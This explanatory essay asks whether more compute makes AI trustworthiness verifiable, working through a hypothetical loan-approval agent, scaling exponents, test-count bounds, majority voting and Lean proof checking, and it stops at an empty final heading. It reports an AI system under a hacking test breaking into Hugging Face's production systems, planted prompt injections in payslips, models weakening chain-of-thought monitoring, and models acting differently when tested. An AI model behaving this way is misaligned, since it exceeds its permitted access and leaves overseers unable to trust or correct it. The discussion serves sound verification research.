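# Can Scaling Compute Buy Verifiable Trust in AI Systems?

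## What does it mean to say that compute can buy trust?

AI developers improve their systems largely by using more computing power. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes progress in machine intelligence mainly to growing computing power. People who must decide whether to rely on these systems also need grounds for trust beyond the developer's word. Researchers, executives and former officials disagree about whether using more computing power also provides those grounds or whether someone has to obtain them separately.

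A hypothetical mid-sized lender is thinking of buying an AI agent that reads personal loan applications, payslips and bank statements, then approves or refuses each loan. The seller reports that the agent agrees with experienced underwriters on 98 per cent of test files, up from 95 per cent for last year's smaller model.

The lender can't tell from that figure how often the agent will approve loans that go bad among the lender's own applicants, who may differ greatly from the people in the test files. It also can't tell whether the agent wrongly refuses one group more often than another, whether the agent's stated reasons for refusals drove its decisions, or whether an applicant can make the agent approve a loan by hiding a sentence in an uploaded payslip. The seller also ran the test, on files it chose, so the lender would want a result that it or someone with no stake in the sale can reproduce.

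### The terms

Compute is the amount of calculation used for an AI system, measured in operations or in money. Training compute is used to make a model. Inference compute is used each time the finished model runs, and the lender can buy more of it by letting the agent reason longer over a file, or by running it five times and taking the majority answer. Checking compute is used for testing, proving or supervising, whoever does it. Some checking compute is now used during training. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model whose training other models had a significant role in supervising. An increase in compute spending therefore does not always go toward capability, which is how well a model performs tasks.

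A scaling law is a fitted formula for how some measured quantity changes with model size, data or compute. The best-known one comes from a 2020 OpenAI paper, and Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, recalls that some of its trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude. It is a power law, so cutting the error by a given proportion always requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The error is a model's average error in predicting text, so a scaling law of this kind doesn't give the lender a default rate.

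Anyone can download, inspect and test the trained parameters (the "weights") of an open-weight model. The lender can therefore run as many trials as it can afford on a copy that will not change. If the seller offers the agent only over the internet, the lender tests whatever version the seller is running that day.

The vocabulary of trust is less settled. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviews 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and calls trustworthiness a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. Some scholars use the word for an objective attribute of the system, others for a quality that people perceive in it. The review also cites a list of five elements (competence, reliability, transparency, benevolence and ethical integrity). The seller's 98 per cent is relevant to the first two at most.

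Trustworthiness here means the properties of a system that make reliance on it warranted. Trust is the reliance itself, and people often trust a system without warrant because it is convenient or familiar. Verification means checking whether a claim is true. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another, and adds that in AI it should work without exposing the developer's secrets. A certification is a formal statement, based on specified evidence, that a system has a stated property under stated conditions. Verifiable trust is reliance backed by evidence that someone who trusts neither the system nor its maker can check.

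### Three things on sale

Extra compute might give the lender an agent that actually decides accurately, fairly and securely. It might provide evidence that settles whether an agent does so. Or it might make such evidence easier to get. People arguing about compute and trust tend to shift from one of these benefits to another, though the lender can have any one without the other two.

Suppose the larger model makes fewer bad loans and states its true reasons, but the seller keeps the weights private, limits outside testing and updates the model without notice. The lender has a better agent but cannot tell it from a worse one marketed with the same claims.

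Suppose instead that the lender downloads an open-weight model to use as its agent. Its staff spend months running the agent on 20,000 past loans with known outcomes, and they find that it would have approved most of the loans that ended in default. The lender has paid a lot for excellent evidence that the agent is unfit for the job.

Checking can also become cheaper while nothing else changes. Suppose an automated tester produces forged payslips for a cent each, where the lender used to pay a consultant. The agent is the same, and the lender learns nothing new until it runs the tests and has some reason to think that they resemble what real fraudsters do. OpenAI has a roughly similar tool, an automated attacker called GPT-Red. According to *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded with prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads) 84 per cent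 of the time, against 13 per cent for human testers. This makes holes much easier to find but does not show when none are left. OpenAI also trained its model GPT-5.6 on these attacks, which may well have improved the property, but a model that has trained against a tester gives weaker evidence when it later withstands that tester's attacks.

### Two views, each in two strengths

The separation view holds that compute used to increase capability does not by itself produce trustworthiness or understanding that anyone can certify. The joint view holds that capability and verifiability improve together. Each view has a strong form, which a single case could refute, and a milder form, which only a pattern of cases could refute.

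| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Separation view | Compute spent on capability never yields certifiable trustworthiness or understanding, however much a developer spends. | It does not do so by default; someone must make a further effort aimed at trustworthiness or at checking. |
| Joint view | Whenever compute makes a system more capable, it always makes the system's trustworthiness easier for an outsider to verify. | It usually does, for most models and most properties that users care about. |

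The weak forms can both be true, although the strong forms contradict each other. If developers add safety work every time they scale up, more capable models may usually be easier to verify even though the compute spent on capability didn't make them so. Telling the weak forms apart requires holding the added safety work fixed while compute grows.

### Who holds the separation view

Taylor (2026) argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that AI capabilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not, and he calls the widening gap "verification asymmetry". Taylor established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models, and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. His main example is an incident from the summer of 2026, when a system using OpenAI's models found a security loophole during a test of its hacking ability and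 used it to break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and stopped it without help, and OpenAI took another five days to trace it to its own test.

Taylor compares this with chip manufacturing, where a test at the end of the line shows only that a wafer failed, but measurements at every step show which step went wrong while there is still time to act. He thinks AI evaluation is still mostly an end-of-line test. He wants public testing tools, evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and federal buyers who ask which constraints a seller checked, how, and within what uncertainty bounds. The lender could ask its seller the same questions now. He makes an exception for mathematics, where anyone can download a machine-checkable proof and verify it in minutes.

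His position is the weak form, since he expects funding and better tools to close the gap. The incident supports his view of the state of checking in 2026, but he doesn't measure checking capacity over time, which he would need to do to show that the gap is widening. He also quickly dismisses the objection that published tests show an adversary what to evade, replying that cryptographic algorithms are public and that people trust them for that reason. But a good cipher stays secure when everyone knows the algorithm because the secret lies in the key. If a developer trains a model on a published test, the model may pass without having the property the test is meant to check.

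*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) offers a reason to expect such a gap. The paper argues that the cost to automate falls exponentially as compute and knowledge accumulate, while the cost to verify stays high because it depends on human time and experience. As the two costs diverge, agents can do more and more work that people cannot afford to check. In the lender's office, an agent might decide 10,000 applications a day. If a reviewer needs twenty minutes for each file, re-examining even 5 per cent of them takes about 21 people working full time, and a cheaper or faster agent does not reduce that number. Murray (2026), in MIT Sloan's *Ideas Made to Matter*, describes the same pressure in software, where reviewers cannot keep up with generated code and companies often ship it anyway. The argument depends on people doing the checking. GPT-Red and the models that helped to supervise Astra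 are attempts to escape that limit, but they require people to trust the checker.

Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, makes a different complaint, about the property. In 2022 he wrote that the quantities that improve with scale, such as success at predicting words, had not captured "genuine comprehension", and that scaling laws are observations that might not hold forever. In his 2025 article he adds that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company with 15 times the compute of its predecessor, still made mistakes in basic arithmetic and spelling, and gave him a confident account of an earthquake that had not happened. He concludes that scaling may be part of the solution but that an AI "we can trust" will probably need new ideas, which is again the weak form.

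His doubts about capability have not held up well. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. His point about trust still holds, because a model can become much more capable and still make unexpected errors. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* summarises the economist Joshua Gans's model of how this happens. He pictures an AI's knowledge as points scattered over a landscape. Scaling makes the points denser and the average gap smaller, so average performance rises, but gaps remain. The user, like the lender with its 98 per cent, sees only an overall score and can't tell whether the task at hand falls into a gap.

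Tunstall-Pedoe (2026) defends the strong form in *The Trust Ceiling*. He calls neural networks, the learned systems behind current AI, "intrinsically untrustworthy", and says that the industry "can't scale its way past" the resulting limit. He argues that neural networks always make some errors, invent plausible falsehoods, cannot faithfully explain themselves and give different answers to the same question. He has a commercial interest in the claim, because his company, UnlikelyAI, is developing an alternative that combines neural networks with conventional rule-based software.

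An error rate above zero does not rule out certification, since a certificate can state a bound on errors without promising none. Tunstall-Pedoe's argument about where the errors occur is more persuasive. Human underwriters mostly make mistakes on hard files, so a supervisor knows which ones to check. A neural network may get a hard file right and fail on one that looks trivial, so a lender that reviews only its large or complicated loans will miss those mistakes. This makes checking more expensive, but it does not show that checking is impossible, and a claim of "never" requires a proof of impossibility or something close to one.

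### Who holds the joint view

AI laboratories and their leaders have said several times that scale improves reliability or control. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) states that scaling unsupervised learning, in which a model learns from large amounts of raw text, "decreases hallucination rates". MSPoweruser's *Will AI Get Out of Control as it Gets Bigger?* reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wrote in May 2025 that larger models are easier to steer than their smaller predecessors. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, discussed Astra in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026). According to a summary by the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, he said that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, put much of the compute into safety and alignment (making a model's aims and conduct fit human intentions), and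 got its best-aligned model so far.

In all of these claims, companies are describing the property in their own products or their own field. None of the companies claims that an outsider can now check the property more easily, which is the half of the joint view that matters most to the lender. Brockman credits compute that OpenAI spent on safety, so his remark does not isolate the effect of scale. Marcus quotes a well-known 2022 post in which Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, wrote "It's all about scale now!" and listed making models "bigger, safer" among the remaining tasks. De Freitas was describing work still to be done, and it would be a stretch to read the post as a claim that bigger models are safer.

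Pachocki comes closest to connecting capability with checking. He writes that progress on alignment and monitoring has been closely intertwined with general AI progress, and he gives the example of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer reads the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. This new way of checking models became possible only because OpenAI had advanced capability by building models that reason in words.

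In the same essay, Pachocki judges Astra "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but says that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, they are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that Astra is less monitorable than Sol, according to OpenAI's own system card. If both of Pachocki's statements are right, alignment improved while one of the main sources of evidence for it got worse.

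The claim of improvement is disputed. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), replies that Astra is better aligned in some ways and perhaps not in others, and asks for a measurable claim, such as a stated percentage fall in misaligned behaviour on typical tasks. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. This case is hard to reconcile with the strong joint view, and the evidence comes from a developer with strong reason to report the opposite. The weak view remains tenable, since one model and one monitoring method are too few to establish a pattern.

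### Proving how a model was trained

Compute for checking could also go toward cryptographic proofs. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proposes using such proofs to show that a developer trained a model exactly as it had declared.

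Before training, the developer publishes a cryptographic fingerprint that commits it to an architecture, a dataset and a set of starting weights. During the run, its machines publish fingerprints of intermediate results at every step. A device that the auditor installs on the network records the traffic between machines, which stops the developer from inventing a consistent history of a run that never took place. The auditor then picks a step and some random entries in that step's calculations. The developer recomputes the step and proves that those entries match the published fingerprints and follow from the declared procedure. If at least 1 per cent of the entries in a calculation are wrong, the chance that *k* random picks miss them all is at most 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>, which is about 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> for 4,605 picks.

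Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add $2–10 million to a $100 million training run, and that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away. They list thirteen open problems, the riskiest of which is producing a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation at a non-trivial scale. Backpropagation is the calculation used to work out how to adjust a model's weights.

Even a flawless proof would establish only that the developer followed its procedure. The developer could add binding claims about total compute, the type of training or the content of the data, but none of those describes what the finished model will do. Suppose the seller trained its loan agent on twenty years of decisions by underwriters who turned away applicants from certain districts. Every step of the proof is valid, yet the agent turns away applicants from the same districts. To infer the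 agent's behaviour from the training procedure, an auditor would need a theory of what a network learns from given data and how it applies that to new cases. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of this kind and is unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board makes a similar distinction. It says outsiders can already verify, or will soon be able to verify, the amount and location of compute, the origin of training data and compliance with testing protocols, but many properties of the models themselves are difficult to verify even for their developers. Compute is easier to verify because it requires large physical installations, which others can detect and measure, and few companies own them. Inspectors may therefore be able to confirm how much compute a developer used long before anyone can confirm the properties of the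 resulting model.

A proof of training would still have some value for the lender, because it would hold the seller to what it had declared about data and method. But the current design covers only the main training run of one type of model. It leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which a developer rewards a model for acting as the developer wants. That stage matters most for a loan agent, because the seller may well have used it to teach the agent whom to approve.

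## How much compute would very high reliability take?

Whatever the seller can prove about the loan agent's training, the lender still needs to know how often the agent fails. If the agent will decide 10,000 applications a day, the lender needs a very low failure rate and evidence that the rate is low. The cost of achieving that rate and the cost of demonstrating it grow at very different speeds.

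### The price of a tenfold cut

If error falls as compute to the power −*a*, cutting the error tenfold takes 10<sup>1/*a*</sup> times as much compute. The compute needed therefore depends mostly on *a*, which researchers estimate by training models of several sizes and fitting a straight line to the results on logarithmic axes.

| Exponent *a* | Compute needed to halve the error | Compute needed to cut it tenfold |
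|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 million times | 10<sup>20</sup> times |
| 0.1 | about 1,000 times | 10<sup>10</sup> times |
| 0.3 | about 10 times | about 2,150 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |

The 2020 OpenAI paper found an exponent of 0.05 for the relationship between training compute and loss, the error in predicting text. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) points out that halving the loss on the paper's main graph, from 6 to 3, took a millionfold increase in compute. It also cites estimates that developers' compute was growing fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three, which together equal about a twelvefold increase a year. At that pace, a 10<sup>20</sup>-fold increase would take more than 18 years, and physical compute would have to grow about 100 billion times. Developers may still find much smaller steps worth paying for, because a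 slightly better model can earn a lot more money.

In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) conclude from these exponents that raising the models' reliability to the standards of scientific inquiry is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, in which scientists estimate a quantity by averaging many random samples. Its error falls with an exponent of 0.5, so cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times the compute, which scientists already find hard to live with. For language models, Coveney and Succi take 0.1 as the most optimistic exponent, at which the same cut takes ten billion times the resources. They put the exponent at 0.05 if the resource is computing power.

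They also suggest why the exponents are so small. A network learns by turning bell-shaped inputs into outputs with a different distribution, often one with heavier tails, where extreme values are more common. Estimating a heavy-tailed quantity accurately takes many more samples. In their worked example, the relevant spread is 100 times the usual one, so the same accuracy needs 10,000 times as many samples. But the calculation omits a fourth root that their definition requires. With the root included, the spread is about three times the usual one, and the same accuracy needs roughly 10 times as many samples. They present the mechanism only as a likely candidate, and the argument about compute doesn't depend on it.

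### Loss and task error

The argument about compute depends on treating loss as a stand-in for mistakes. Coveney and Succi themselves call loss a "slippery and ill-defined concept" and acknowledge that a slightly wrong guess at the next word often doesn't matter. If a letter to an applicant could say either "refused" or "declined", a model that is unsure which word comes next has some loss even though it makes no error.

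Because text is partly unpredictable, the loss also has a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the scaling law as *L*(*C*) = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *AC*<sup>−α</sup>, where *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the floor and only the excess above it shrinks with compute. A tenfold cut in the whole loss may therefore be impossible with any amount of compute, even for a model that no longer makes mistakes on the task at hand. The slope also differs between experimental regimes, so the paper treats the law as a local empirical model, and extending it by twenty orders of magnitude is a guess.

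*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measures task accuracy directly. It covers 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters tested on twelve benchmarks. The formula −log *Q* = *A*/*C*<sup>α</sup> fits the results well, where *Q* is the share of correct answers, *C* is training compute, and *A* and α differ by benchmark. When *Q* is close to 1, −log *Q* is almost the same as the error rate, so on this formula the error rate follows a power law with no floor.

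Krajewski and colleagues then predicted the accuracy of larger models, trained with up to 6.7 times the compute used for the fit, with an average error of about two percentage points. A developer can use a forecast like that to plan a training run, but the lender can't rely on it because the error is far larger than the difference between 99.9 and 99.99 per cent. The formula also rests on the assumption that unlimited compute would bring perfect accuracy, which mislabelled or ambiguous test items can prevent.

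Measured errors on a task can fall much faster than loss. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) describes models that reason by generating a sequence of images. Their error per step fell as a power of the number of parameters, with exponents of 0.36 on text tasks and 0.34 on a curve-tracing task. A model three and a half times larger than any used for the fit came within 2 and 8 per cent of the predictions. If the training data grow in proportion to the parameters, compute grows as the square of the number of parameters, so the exponents for compute are half as large. A tenfold cut in error would then take about 360,000 to 760,000 times as much compute. Few developers could afford that, but it is about fourteen orders of magnitude less than 10<sup>20</sup>.

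Coveney and Succi's arithmetic is correct for reducing loss through training compute alone. It does not give the compute needed to reduce the lender's failure rate, and no one has measured a scaling exponent for that rate.

### Errors that no compute removes

Some errors would remain with unlimited compute. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, defines a reliability ceiling for a task as

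*R*\* = *I*(*X*;*Y*) / *H*(*Y*).

Here *H*(*Y*) is the uncertainty about the right output *Y* before anyone has seen the input *X*, and *I*(*X*;*Y*) is how much of that uncertainty the input removes. A model works only from its input, and no processing can add information about the answer that the input lacks. Majumdar concludes that no model can exceed the ceiling, whatever its size or design.

Suppose that 10 per cent of the lender's borrowers default, and that even a perfect reading of the application files could only sort applicants into two equal groups, with default rates of 2 and 18 per cent. The uncertainty about default is 0.47 bits before reading a file and 0.41 bits on average afterwards, so the ceiling on the share of uncertainty removed is about 0.12. A larger model can't raise it, because the files don't contain the missing facts, such as who will lose a job next year.

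Majumdar's measure shows whether a task has a limit, but it does not translate directly into a failure rate. A ceiling of 0.12 does not mean that the best model is right 12 per cent of the time, because a model that predicts repayment for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time here and removes no uncertainty.

He splits the gap between the ceiling and 1 into two parts. Better inputs, such as retrieved documents or data from a credit register, can close the resolvable part. The subjective part remains because the right answer depends on taste, as in creative writing. Next year's job losses fit neither part well, since they are matters of fact that nobody can know when the decision is made. Formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code have a ceiling of 1, so the theory gives no reason why reliability on them should stop short of perfection.

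The lender can use this when deciding what counts as a failure. If any approved loan that goes bad counts, the ceiling is low and no seller can promise high reliability. The ceiling rises to 1 if a failure is instead a decision that breaks the lender's written rules, provided the file contains everything the rules mention.

### Repeated attempts

The lender can also use more inference compute. Suppose each run of the agent is right on 80 per cent of files and the runs err independently. The lender runs the agent 11 times on every file and takes the majority answer, which is wrong only if at least six runs are wrong. The chance of that is the sum of C(11, *k*) × 0.2<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.8<sup>11−*k*</sup> for *k* from 6 to 11, where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of 11. This comes to about 1.2 per cent.

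Eleven runs, which take 11 times the compute of one, cut the error from 20 per cent to 1.2 per cent, and 21 runs would cut it to about 0.1 per cent. If the runs are independent, the error falls exponentially as compute grows, which is faster than any power law.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which requires 1,048,575 moves in the right order. A model that gets 99 per cent of moves right would typically make a mistake within the first hundred or so. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a fairly small model and sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other. They also discarded badly formatted answers, on the grounds that a model that gets the format wrong has often got the reasoning wrong too. The system completed the puzzle without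 an error.

In the worst case, all the wrong samples agree. If each sample is right with probability *p*, the wrong answer then wins with probability 1 / (1 + (*p*/(1−*p*))<sup>*k*</sup>), or about one in 96 million for *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4. With these values, each move takes about four samples, and the system has a 99 per cent chance of finishing the million moves without a mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues' system overcame the limits of the language models inside it, which Coveney and Succi thought "highly unlikely" for systems of AI agents. But the conditions were favourable. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and each step had a single right answer, which was the one the models were most likely to give. A loan decision is harder to divide into steps like these.

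Voting also depends on the runs making independent mistakes. Suppose that every run makes the same mistake on 5 per cent of files and that the runs err independently on the rest, with each run still 80 per cent accurate overall. The majority of 11 is then wrong on about 5.3 per cent of files, and adding more runs cannot bring that below 5 per cent. Copies of one agent share their weights and read the same file, so an instruction hidden in a payslip that fools one run will probably fool the others.

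Software engineers had the same hope for programs that separate teams write from one specification. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this can happen even when the teams share nothing, because some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too. The lender would probably gain some reliability by taking a vote among models from different developers, but it would have to measure how much.

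### How many clean tests a claim needs

Testing can put an upper bound on an agent's failure rate. Suppose that the agent fails on each case with a fixed probability *p* and that the test cases are independent draws from the cases it will meet in use. The chance that it passes all *n* tests is (1−*p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If it does pass them all, a tester who wants 95 per cent confidence rules out every value of *p* for which that chance is below 5 per cent. The largest remaining value satisfies (1−*p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, or *n* ln(1−*p*) ≈ −3.00. For small *p*, ln(1−*p*) is very close to −*p*, so the largest failure rate not ruled out is about 3/*n*.

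| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If the lender ran the agent on its 20,000 past loans and found no breach of its rules, it could claim a breach rate below 1.5 in 10,000. At 10,000 applications a day, that rate still allows one or two breaches a day. To support a rate below one in a million, the lender would need about 3 million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million if one test failed.

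Confirming a claim that is ten times stricter takes ten times as many tests. That increase is small compared with training, where a tenfold improvement takes 2,150 times the compute even with an exponent of 0.3, but large compared with voting. Going from 11 independent runs to 21 cuts the error about twelvefold for less than twice the compute, but demonstrating the improvement takes about twelve times as many tests, each with 21 runs. Where voting works, a seller can therefore make its agent more reliable much faster than anyone can confirm it by testing. This supports the weak separation view, at least for evidence that consists only of clean tests.

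### The aviation target

Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, a system that only just meets this target has about a one in ten chance of causing at least one such failure. That risk is for a single system, and each aircraft may carry many critical systems, so the target is not excessive.

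By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years for one copy of the system, or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, got a similar result for a slightly different requirement, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

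Engineers had hoped to do better by extrapolating from the bugs they found. The failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, so engineers can fit a curve to it and predict later failure rates. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to about 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend held, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. Progress slows because each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the one before.

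Littlewood and Strigini argue that someone who starts with no information about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failure should give it an even chance of running for another *t* hours. An even chance of a billion hours without failure therefore takes a billion hours of testing. Any stronger claim relies on other evidence, and Littlewood and Strigini examine the usual kinds. If all ten earlier products of a development method met their targets, for example, the chance that the next one will is still only 11 in 12. They found that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability, although it recommends statistical testing of critical software.

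Butler and Finelli's argument concerns systems that respond many times a second. They make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait shrinks to 1.3 years, or to 16 days at one input a month. A loan agent is more like these slow systems than like a flight computer, because the lender counts failures per application and can run thousands of copies at once. But Butler and Finelli add that someone must decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. If a reviewer needs twenty minutes for each file, three million tests require a million hours of review.

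### Cheap tests and forecasts

If a machine also judges the answers, most of that cost disappears. At a cent per case, including the judging, the lender could run three million tests for $30,000. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their argument and agree that fast, cheap computers have made very extensive testing feasible. They say the limit on what can be validated depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. They reject the common reading that they had set a fixed limit for all software, such as one failure in 10,000 demands.

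They add that when tests are easy to run, the doubt shifts to the software that runs them and to the "oracle", meaning whatever determines whether an answer is correct. Suppose the lender uses another model as its oracle. If that model misses one failure in ten at random, the lender can make up for it by running 11 per cent more tests. If it always misses one kind of failure, perhaps because it misreads the same payslips as the agent, no number of tests will reveal that kind. The model may also raise false alarms. At one per thousand files, three million tests would produce 3,000 false alarms, and people would need 1,000 hours to check them at twenty minutes each.

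Testers can also get more information from each test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) replaces pass or fail with an estimate of how likely each test query is to draw out an unwanted response. A query that does so once in a thousand tries scores 0.001 instead of counting as a pass. The paper then fits a line to the ten highest scores, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The fit assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability falls as a power of the number of queries.

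Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries succeeds with probability 0.0001 and the riskiest of 1,000 with probability 0.001. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 9.2 and 6.9, so the value falls by a quarter when the number of queries grows tenfold. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase, it reaches 3.9 at 100,000 queries, which corresponds to a success probability of about 2 per cent. A tester who has seen no failure in 1,000 ordinary tests then has reason to expect a fairly effective attack among the next 100,000.

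Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on several of the company's Claude models, using queries seeking instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler statistical model's forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time. In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. In a smaller test they sampled complete responses, which takes much more compute, and the forecasts were still accurate.

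The forecast is very useful as an early warning because it can reveal a danger before anyone has seen a failure. It is much weaker as support for a certificate. The 3/*n* rule gives a bound with a stated confidence, while the forecast is a best guess that underestimates the risk about a third of the time. Jones and colleagues also checked it only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the test set. They expect the line to extend further but have not tested this, because it would take millions or billions of queries.

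### Correlated tests and changed conditions

Both the bound and the forecast assume that test cases are drawn from the cases the system will meet, and the bound also assumes that they are independent. Automated tests can easily fail to be independent. Suppose a generator produces three million loan files by making 100 variants of each of 30,000 templates, changing only names and amounts. If the agent treats all the variants of a template alike, the lender has in effect run only 30,000 tests, and the bound is one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. When outcomes within a template are only partly correlated, survey statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (*m*−1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With *m* = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, three million tests are equivalent to about 275,000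 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly one in 92,000.

A change in conditions weakens the test evidence more. Suppose that a fraction *f* of real applications are of a kind that the tests did not include, and that the agent fails on these at an unknown rate *q*. The overall failure rate is then at most (1−*f*) × 3/*n* + *f* × *q*. If 1 per cent of applicants are of the new kind, the overall failure rate could still be 1 per cent after three million clean tests, because *q* could be as high as 1. Another three million tests on the old kind of applicant would barely change this bound. But 300 clean tests on the new kind would lower it to about 1 in 10,000, so the lender gains more from finding out who its applicants are than from buying more compute.

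Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software in 1993. A program's reliability depends on its environment, and they knew of no way to carry a figure from one environment to another. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in the kind of query, and they warn that real adversaries may adapt to the model. A fraudster keeps trying payslips until one works and then reuses it, so a failure that would occur once in a million files in random testing may occur every day. A model that detects a test and behaves differently in it undermines the bound in a similar way.

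An update changes the agent itself. Littlewood and Strigini observe that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that confidence returns only after the repaired program has run for a long time without failing. A seller that updates its loan agent every month would have to repeat all three million tests each time, or show in some other way that the update had not affected the behaviour those tests covered.

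## When can an AI's answers be checked without trusting the AI?

A seller's monthly update matters far less when each answer comes with its own evidence. Someone who can check every answer can discard the bad ones and doesn't need to know how often the model fails. Software can already check mathematical proofs and some properties of programs. Developers in these fields have used extra compute to produce results that outsiders can verify, which is the strongest case for the joint view.

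### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs in a formal language. Lean, the most popular one, appeared in 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no mathematician can personally verify every result in the field. Lean eases this bottleneck.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, uses a small theorem as an example: the square of an odd number is odd. Someone first writes two things in Lean's language, the definition that a number *n* is odd if there is a whole number *k* with *n* = 2*k* + 1, and the theorem that if *n* is odd, then *n* × *n* is odd.

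The prover, a person or an AI model, then looks for a proof. If *n* = 2*k* + 1, then *n* × *n* = 4*k*² + 4*k* + 1 = 2(2*k*² + 2*k*) + 1, so 2*k*² + 2*k* is the whole number that the definition requires. The prover writes this as a few short commands, such as one to expand a product. Lean converts them into a full proof in which each step applies a rule of Lean's logic.

Finally, a small program called the kernel checks every step of the full proof and confirms that the conclusion is exactly the stated theorem. If any step fails, it rejects the proof. The check doesn't rely on who or what wrote the proof, or on the part of Lean that converts commands into full proofs, which de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, calls "untrusted by design". A mistake in that part may block a valid proof, but a correct kernel still rejects invalid ones.

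An outsider therefore has to trust the kernel, the computer it runs on and the rules of Lean's logic. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves that, for statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers, those rules yield the same theorems as standard set theory plus the assumption that infinitely many sets of a certain enormous size exist. Anyone who accepts the set theory and the added assumption has no further reason to doubt Lean's rules for statements of that kind.

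### What extra compute adds

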